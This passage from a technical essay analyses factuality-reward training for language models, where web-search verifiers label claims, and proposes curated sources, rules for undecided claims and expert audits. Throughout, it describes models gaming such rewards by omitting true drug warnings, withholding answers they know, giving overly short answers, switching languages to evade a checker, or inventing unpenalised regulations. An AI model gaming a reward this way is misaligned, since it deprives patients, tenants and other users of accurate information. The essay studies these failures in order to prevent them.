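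Adding a claim to an answer raises the expected reward only if the claim's chance of being labelled supported is greater than the answer's current score. Suppose F of an answer's T claims are supported, so its reward is F/(T+1). Adding a claim with probability s of being labelled supported changes the expected reward to (F+s)/(T+2), which is higher only if s is greater than F/(T+1). If an answer scores 0.95, for example, adding a fact with a 90% chance of being labelled supported lowers the expected reward.

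Specialist facts often have a much lower chance than that. New wording on drug labels, for example, rarely appeared in the search snippets that Walters and colleagues collected. The policy model can learn to leave out a new warning without calculating any of this, because some of its answers will happen to omit the warning and GRPO will make those answers more likely.

Adding a claim to an answer can never raise the binary reward, but it can lose all of it. If each true claim has a 2% chance of seeming to contradict a passage, and these chances are independent, an entirely correct answer earns the reward 67% of the time with 20 claims (0.98²⁰) and 82% of the time with ten. When Chen and colleagues at Washington weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model, their model began to earn the reward with overly short, uninformative answers.

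Their results on PopQA, the set of short factual questions, show that a model can withhold correct answers it is still able to give. When the model was allowed to answer "I don't know", the share of questions it answered correctly fell from about 20% before the binary training to 18% after it, based on the published rates. When the researchers required an answer every time, the share was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. The credit for "I don't know" can explain this result without any false rejections, but false rejections would further encourage the model to withhold answers.

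Training with a checker that rejects correct work can also change how a model answers. In one of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the checker rejected everything written in English, and the Qwen model learned to do its sums in Chinese. When a model answers questions about drug safety and the checker rejects a correct warning because no page supports it, the easiest way to avoid rejection is to leave the warning out. That omission could harm a patient as much as a false claim that the checker wrongly accepted, and she would have no way of noticing it.

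### How large the effect is likely to be

Models learn most popular errors before this kind of training begins. In Rad and colleagues' theory, training can only change how often a model gives answers that it already gives sometimes, so the reward can't introduce an eviction deadline that the model would never have written. But it can make a correct answer rarer. If a model gives the correct deadline of five days half of the time, a reward that favours ten days makes it give that answer less often. Zhu and Kang found this effect when they let their models try each problem several times. The model trained on wrong answers solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the original model, although it did slightly better on the first try.

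The small size of Meta's experiment is a better reason to expect a small effect. The main training stage used about 4,000 questions, once each. A single question about eviction is unlikely to determine which deadline the model gives. Training is more likely to reinforce errors that affect many questions, such as the belief that supplements generally work or the habit of stating rules without conditions. A longer run, or one that concentrated on medical and legal questions, would increase the risk of teaching the model errors about individual facts.

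These rewards may still make models more accurate on average. Meta's model raised its share of supported claims, and most of those claims are presumably true, but popular errors would have raised that share too. The average can also rise while a model gets worse at some questions. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of models that learned from their own majority answers. The average score stayed level or rose, while the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%. Similarly, a model that has become more accurate about biographies may still give a wrong answer to a tenant who has five days to respond.

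Using a stronger model as the verifier may prevent some of this. In another study in the survey, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A strong verifier is also more likely to detect that an explainer covers the wrong state. But it gets the same search results as a weak one, and its knowledge of the law may be out of date. If it recognises that the pages are unreliable, it can withhold credit for ten days, but without the code it still can't confirm five. The answer with the highest reward would then be the one that doesn't mention the deadline.

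## Restricting sources, withholding reward and auditing verdicts

The most direct remedy is to stop the verifier from reading weak pages. A laboratory can replace the open web with a collection it has chosen, such as guidelines and journal articles for medicine, statutes and judgments for law, and tax authorities' notices for personal finance. The pages that list a ten-day deadline for answering an eviction notice wouldn't be in the collection, so the verifier couldn't use them to support the claim. However, many true claims would lose their support too.

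### A medical library in place of Google

Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) measured that drawback for medicine in *MedScore*. They took 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer patients, and had a large Llama model expand each doctor's reply without changing the advice. GPT-4o-mini then split the expanded answers into claims. Mistral Small 3 checked each claim against the doctor's original reply and, separately, against ten passages from a library made up of PubMed, medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.

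On average, the doctor's reply supported 94.7% of the claims in an answer, while the library supported 70.1%. So roughly a quarter of the claims had a doctor's support but failed the check against the library. Some of those doctors may have been wrong, and the 94.7% includes a few statements about the conversation itself, which no library could confirm. But when the researchers read the verifier's output, they found that it rejected true claims mainly because the passages lacked the information. For example, a doctor had told a massage therapist that most surgeons advise four to eight weeks away from physically demanding work after removal of a wrist cyst. The verifier rejected this because the passages gave no general recommendation.

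The library didn't prevent false support either. The verifier sometimes accepted an overly general claim because many documents seemed to match it, even though the claim was false for the patient who had asked. The legal explainer that leaves out Scotland poses the same problem.

Choosing the library also takes trial and error. The team removed Wikipedia after searches returned plots from medical films and television shows. PubMed supplied 91% of the retrieved passages, but scores were two to three points lower with PubMed alone than with either of the smaller collections. This may be because research papers report the results of particular studies, while textbooks state the general rules that answers to patients tend to repeat.

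MedScore does fix one of VeriScore's gaps. VeriScore found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers and averaged 3.9 per answer, compared with 11.9 for MedScore. Much of the difference comes from advice, which MedScore turns into statements, so that "take ibuprofen for pain" becomes "ibuprofen is helpful for pain". The advice to avoid fat with pancreatic cancer would therefore reach the verifier. However, a larger share of MedScore's claims are badly formed. In a hand check of ten answers, 74% of its claims were valid, compared with 92% of VeriScore's, though MedScore still produced almost three times as many valid claims.

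### Statutes and tax rules

No comparable test appears to exist for law or personal finance. An official collection could be more complete in these fields, because a legislature publishes every Act it passes and a tax authority publishes every limit it sets. But the Stanford and Yale study of legal research tools found that a good collection doesn't prevent errors about jurisdiction or date.

Each provision in a legal collection would therefore need labels giving the place where it applies, the date it took effect and any date it ended. The extractor would take a place and a date from the user's question and attach them to each claim, and the search would return only provisions that match. If the question were about Scotland in 2026, "An unmarried partner has no claim on the other partner's savings" would become a claim about Scotland in 2026. If the question names no place, the safe verdict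 is "undecided".

The laboratory could check some financial claims without a search engine. The 401(k) limits fit in a table with a row for each year and a column for each age group, and a short program can look up the figure. The hard part is still the extractor, which has to identify the year and age group the answer refers to.

A verifier restricted to statutes would have to infer that unmarried partners fall outside the divorce rules. A useful collection would also include official explanations, such as the House of Commons Library's paper on cohabitation, and someone would have to revise or remove them when the law changed.

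### Rewarding the search for better sources

A laboratory can also let the search system use the whole web but train it to prefer good sources. *ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose where to look next for evidence about a claim. The network can search the general web, Wikipedia, academic papers, fact-checking sites, social media or Reddit, look for evidence against the claim, or stop. After each search it receives a reward that depends mainly on how much the new evidence raised the system's own estimate of its reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Finding an official or authoritative source adds 0.1 to the reward, and each search subtracts 0.01.

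This reward trains the search system, not the policy model, but it could give the policy model's verifier better evidence. The bonus is modest, and the formula also appears to give up to 0.2 for four new pieces of evidence of any kind, so the system can earn more by finding more evidence than by finding authoritative sources. A language model decides which sources count as authoritative, and it might well accept a supplement maker's polished website. The researchers did not test the system without the bonus, so its effect is unknown.

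They did test the system with groups of sources removed, apparently on 30 claims that included health but had no category for law or personal finance. It judged 24 claims correctly with every source available, 17 without Wikipedia and the fact-checking sites, and 19 without social media. Thirty claims are too few to rank the sources, but the drop without social media suggests that removing a weak kind of source can also remove correct verdicts.

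Without the search for contrary evidence, the total also fell to 19, and the system caught six of the 12 false claims instead of nine. Adding such a search to VeriScore would roughly double its searches, but it might find the specialist page that a search for the false claim misses.

Wang and colleagues also tested their system on 200 false claims that they had made more convincing or backed with planted passages. Using the model DeepSeek-V3.2, the system judged 64% correctly, compared with 40% for the best rival. Since all 200 claims were false, any system inclined to answer "false" would do well on them. On claims about Covid-19, Wang and colleagues' system scored 48% with a smaller model, while a rival scored 52%.

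There is some separate evidence that rewarding the choice of sources matters. He and colleagues, who built the fact-checking model Veri-R1, trained one version with a reward for citing the right evidence and one without. The version without the reward improved at choosing evidence for about 40 training steps and then got worse, while the other kept improving. Their data already specified the right evidence for each claim, but a laboratory would need experts to prepare such data for medical or legal claims.

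### Filtering by date and removing copies

A filter that keeps only recent pages would remove the Children Act 1989, which is still in force, and keep a news story about a reform that Parliament hasn't passed. The dates when a rule applies are more useful, and official texts often state them. Explainers often give only a publication date, which a site's owner can change without revising the text. For figures that change every year, a laboratory can give each stored page an expiry date. The verifier would then stop using a page about the 2025 contribution limit after 31 December 2025, except to check claims about 2025.

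Software can remove copies by breaking each page into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and measuring what share of them two pages have in common. If the share is above a chosen threshold, the software gives the verifier the text once, with the names of all the sites that published it. The experiment by Schuster and colleagues suggests this would help, since repetition stopped swaying the models once they received a single copy naming both sources.

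Law firms often quote statutes word for word, so the software must keep the official text and discard the quotation. A bigger limitation is that the software detects only copied wording. A content farm can have a language model rewrite an explainer so that few five-word sequences survive, and two pages written by similar models can share an error even if neither copied the other.

### Official pages that change

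All of these filters depend on official pages being right. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its page on vaccines and autism. National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025) dates the rewrite to the week of 21 November and reports that it stunned the agency's scientists. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) also reported the change that week. Both outlets are openly hostile to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., but the content of the edit isn't in dispute.

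The old page said that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. According to Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026), the new version said that those studies had not ruled out that childhood vaccines cause autism, and that health authorities had ignored research supporting a link. Years of research have found no causal link, and the World Health Organization repeated that conclusion in December. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed at the top of the page.

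Suppose a verifier accepts only the CDC as a source for claims about vaccines. Before the CDC edited its page, the verifier would have labelled "vaccines do not cause autism" supported. After the edit, the page's heading agreed with the claim but its text disputed it, so the claim would be inconclusive under VeriScore's definitions and earn nothing. Under the Washington reward, a whole answer could drop to 0 for containing that sentence. *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the agency had revised the page again but still described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not based on evidence.

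Guidance can also change and then change back. In January 2026 Kennedy altered the childhood vaccination schedule without going through the CDC's advisory committee, and a federal judge later temporarily invalidated the change, according to *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* in the newsletter yourlocalepidemiologist. If a laboratory had filled its document store between the two decisions, the model would have trained on a schedule that a court later blocked.

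These cases show that an official body can be the authority on one kind of claim and not on another. The Internal Revenue Service sets the contribution limit, so its notice is enough to verify the figure. A health agency decides which vaccines it recommends, but changing its web page doesn't change whether a vaccine is safe. For claims about safety and other facts that an agency doesn't decide, a laboratory could require agreement between several sources, such as the World Health Organization, agencies in different countries and systematic reviews, and return no verdict if one of them disagrees. It could also keep dated copies of pages and have a specialist read each change before adding the new version to the collection. That takes staff time and would delay genuine updates, including new drug warnings. The specialist would also have to check authorship, since some pages on respected sites,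 including PubMed Central, may be machine-written.

### What to do with claims that have no good source

Stricter source requirements leave more claims undecided, so the reward needs a rule for counting them. In an example answer with 20 claims, an authoritative source supports 12, only weak pages support five, and nothing supports the other three. The table applies the first term of the reward that Chen and colleagues used at Meta, F/(T+1), under three rules. The last two columns show the reward if the model deletes the eight claims without authoritative support, and if it instead keeps them and adds five invented claims that no page mentions.

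| Rule | Reward | After deleting the eight claims | After adding five inventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count weak support as support | 17/21 = 0.81 | 12/13 = 0.92 | 17/26 = 0.65 |
| Refuse credit for weak support | 12/21 = 0.57 | 12/13 = 0.92 | 12/26 = 0.46 |
| Drop every undecided claim from the count | 12/13 = 0.92 | 12/13 = 0.92 | 12/13 = 0.92 |

If weak support counts, the model does best by deleting only the three claims with no support, which gives 17/18, or 0.94. It keeps the five claims that weak pages repeat, whether or not they are true, so counting weak support spreads the ten-day eviction deadline.

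If weak support earns no reward, all eight claims lower the total, and deleting them raises it by 0.35. Some may be popular errors, but others may be true but missing from the library, like the surgeons' advice about time off work. The model would learn to include only what an official text confirms, and a patient could lose useful advice.

Dropping undecided claims has the same effect as giving each of them credit equal to the answer's score, here 0.92 of a point. This neither rewards the model for repeating a popular error nor penalizes it for including a true but obscure fact. But it also lets the model invent a regulation without penalty, as long as no authoritative source contradicts it, and officials seldom publish denials of rules that don't exist. If the judge that awards Meta's bonus favors detailed answers, inventions could also help the model earn it.

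The eviction example shows why a laboratory might still choose this rule. The table applies the three rules to the answers from the previous section. For those answers, the search found only weak pages that give the figure as ten days.

| Rule | Says ten days (false) | Says five days (true) | Omits the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count weak evidence | 0.952 | 0.905 | 0.950 |
| Refuse credit | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.950 |
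| Drop undecided claims | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

The first rule favours the false deadline and the second favours silence. Under the third, all the answers get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't change how the model answers this question. That is reasonable when the verifier can't determine the answer.

Giving weakly supported claims partial credit mostly has the same effect as refusing them credit. If a weakly supported claim earns half a point, the 20-claim answer scores 14.5/21, or 0.69. Adding another such claim lowers the score to 15/22, or 0.68, because a claim raises the score only if its credit is higher than the answer's current score. Once an answer scores above 0.5, the model does better to leave these claims out.

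Another compromise is to drop claims for which the search finds only weak evidence, on either side, but still count claims for which it finds none. The example then gives 12/16, or 0.75. The eviction deadline would still not affect the score. A regulation that no page mentions would lower the score by the same amount whether it was real or invented, and an invented one that happened to match a careless blog post would still go unpenalized. No published experiment appears to compare these rules on specialist claims.

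*FARCA* (2026) replaces the fixed labels with a sliding scale. Its verifier gives each claim a support score h between 0 and 1. The method converts this to 2h − 1, so full support earns 1, a neutral result 0 and contradiction −1. It then multiplies the result by a reliability weight, estimated from how much the verdict depends on the key evidence. A claim with h = 0.9 and a weight of 0.25 would earn 0.2 instead of 0.8. This should reduce the reward when a verifier ignores the pages and relies on what it learned in training. The weight doesn't measure the quality of the evidence, so the claim about the ten-day deadline could receive a high weight if its verdict depends entirely on a property manager's page. A laboratory would need a second weight for the quality of the source.

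### Rewards that avoid searching

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, describes a way to reward answers during training without consulting web pages. Before training, the original model answers each question eight times, and the claims in its answers are extracted and checked against a stored copy of Wikipedia. The confirmed claims become a checklist for that question. Both confirmed and refuted claims are used to train a small second model to estimate whether a claim is true. During training, an answer earns reward for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it, and for making claims that the second model rates as likely to be true.

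The researchers' method raised the score of Qwen2.5-14B on FActScore, the Wikipedia-based metric, from 46.8% to 61.2% when training started from the base version. Training on FActScore itself raised it to 54.8%. When training started from a version that had already learned from another model's answers, FActScore training did better, reaching 57.6% compared with 55.7% for the researchers' method. Their reward took about two seconds to compute per answer, compared with about 11 for VeriScore, when both ran their steps in parallel.

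The checklist is needed for the same reason as Meta's comparison with a reference answer. When the team rewarded only the second model's estimate of truth, the FActScore rose to 69.6%, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers in only 15.3% of comparisons on one difficult set of questions.

This method keeps content farms and forums out of the reward, but it moves part of the circularity into the models. The checklist can contain only facts that the original model already stated, so training can't add the correct eviction deadline if the model never gives it. The checklist and the second model's training examples both exclude claims that Wikipedia neither confirms nor refutes, which probably include many legal deadlines and drug warnings. The second model would then have to rate such claims by how plausible they seem, and popular errors usually seem plausible. Li and colleagues acknowledge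 that their approach could reinforce the original model's mistakes, and point to the Wikipedia checks as a partial safeguard, though these checks help least with subjects that Wikipedia covers poorly.

Calibration-aware generation, which Luo and colleagues compared with the Meta and Washington rewards, also leaves search out of the final stages of training. The researchers have a model write out its reasoning, then use VeriScore with web search to find what share of the claims in each step has support. They label steps above a threshold "reliable" and the others "unreliable", and GPT-5 rewrites the answer to keep only what the reliable steps support. The model then learns from about 5,000 of these examples to label its own reasoning and base its answer on the steps it labels reliable.

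Qwen3-8B's score on VeriScore's combined measure rose from 65.6 to 69.1, and to 70.6 after further training with a larger model as its teacher. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 61.5 to 71.8, compared with about 68 for each of the two search-based rewards. The Qwen3 models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter. A method that only taught Qwen3-8B to decline when unsure scored 30.2, mainly because the measure increases with the number of supported claims.

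These gains don't show that the method avoids weak pages, because VeriScore's web searches supplied both the training labels and the test scores. If several explainers repeat the ten-day deadline, the model learns to label that step reliable. If the search finds nothing about a new drug warning, the model learns to label the warning unreliable and leave it out. This is the same circularity as before, but it is easier to fix because it enters only once, when the researchers prepare the labels. A laboratory could have specialists check 5,000 examples, or take the labels from an official collection, which would be much harder to do for every answer in a long training run.

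The same paper also supports giving the model documents when it answers a user. With documents, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 84.4 on biographies, compared with 39.9 without them and 49.7 after the first stage of training. On another set of questions, documents raised its score only from 71.2 to 73.2. For a tax figure that changes every year, supplying the current notice seems safer than training the model to remember the number. But if the documents come from an ordinary web search, they will include low-quality pages.

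### Auditing the verdicts

None of these changes reveals how often the verifier is wrong about medicine, law or finance. To find out, a laboratory has to have specialists check a sample of its verdicts. A workable procedure would be:

1. Draw verdicts at random from the training run, separately for each field, and save the pages the verifier saw and the date of the search.
2. Give each claim to two specialists in that field, with the user's question but without the verdict, and let them use any source.
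3. Have them label the claim true, false or impossible to settle as written, and bring in a third specialist where they disagree.
4. Show them the saved pages and ask whether these support the claim. Record the best source among them: an authoritative text, an expert explanation, a weak page or nothing relevant.
5. Report false support and false rejection for each field, along with the share of claims that the specialists couldn't settle.

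The fourth step distinguishes search failures, where the pages support a false claim, from misreadings, where the verifier accepts a false claim that the pages don't support. The audit of VeriScore by Amatya and colleagues could detect only misreadings.

With 400 verdicts and an error rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or about three percentage points. If the 400 are split equally between three fields, the margin within each field grows to about five points. Keeping it at three points for every field would take about 1,150 verdicts in total. If two specialists each spent 20 minutes on every claim, 400 claims would take about 270 hours of their combined time.

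The report also has to state what each percentage is a share of. Suppose an audit of 400 verdicts gave these invented results:

| Verdict | Claim is true | Claim is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 270 | 30 |
| Unsupported | 60 | 40 |

Only 10% of the supported verdicts are wrong (30 of 300), but the verifier accepted 43% of the false claims (30 of 70) and rejected 18% of the true ones (60 of 330). With these rates, the formula by Rad and colleagues gives J = 1 − 0.43 − 0.18 = 0.39. Because J is positive, training should reduce errors on average, though J can still be negative for particular questions.

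A random sample would therefore miss many of the verdicts that affect what the model learns. In the eviction example, only the verdict on the deadline does. An audit should oversample verdicts that differ between answers to the same question, and correct for this when calculating overall rates. It could also check every answer to some questions, to look for cases where false answers consistently receive more reward.

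Specialists won't always agree, as Joseph and colleagues found with health claims from Reddit. If a laboratory requires every claim to be labelled true or false, it will count some of this disagreement as verifier error. It would also be useful to know if a high share of claims can't be settled, since that would mean the extractor is passing on claims that lack a place, a date or a type of patient.

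### What MedFact can test

An existing dataset can cover part of this work. In *MEDFACT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 7,409 claims from a language model's answers to 1,321 Chinese medical questions. For each claim, they took the top three documents from a Google search and had a model extract the relevant sentences. Two undergraduates with medical backgrounds made the final decision on each label after reviewing a model's suggestion. About 66% of the claims were supported, 21% partially supported, 10% uncertain and 1% refuted. For the remaining 2%, the evidence was irrelevant.

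MedFact is a good test of whether a verifier can detect insufficient evidence, and every rule for undecided claims depends on that ability. The models did badly. One claim gave the normal range for a liver enzyme as 8 to 40 units per litre. The evidence described the enzyme but gave no range. The right label was therefore "uncertain", but a model chose "partially supported". On a 0-to-100 scale that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, people scored 70 for the uncertain label, GPT-4o scored 40 and Qwen3-32B scored 4. The Washington team used Qwen3-32B as its verifier, but Chen and colleagues tested it in Chinese, with step-by-step reasoning switched off and with different instructions, so the Washington verifier may do better.

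MedFact can't measure false support, because its labels record whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If the top three documents were pages from supplement shops that agreed with a false claim, "supported" would be the correct label. The dataset is also a weak test of whether a verifier catches contradictions, since only about 72 of its 7,409 claims are refuted, and only about 15 of those are in the test set. The students started from a model's suggestions, which may have influenced them. The questions, claims and evidence already exist, so a laboratory could make MedFact more useful by having doctors judge whether 400 of its claims are true.
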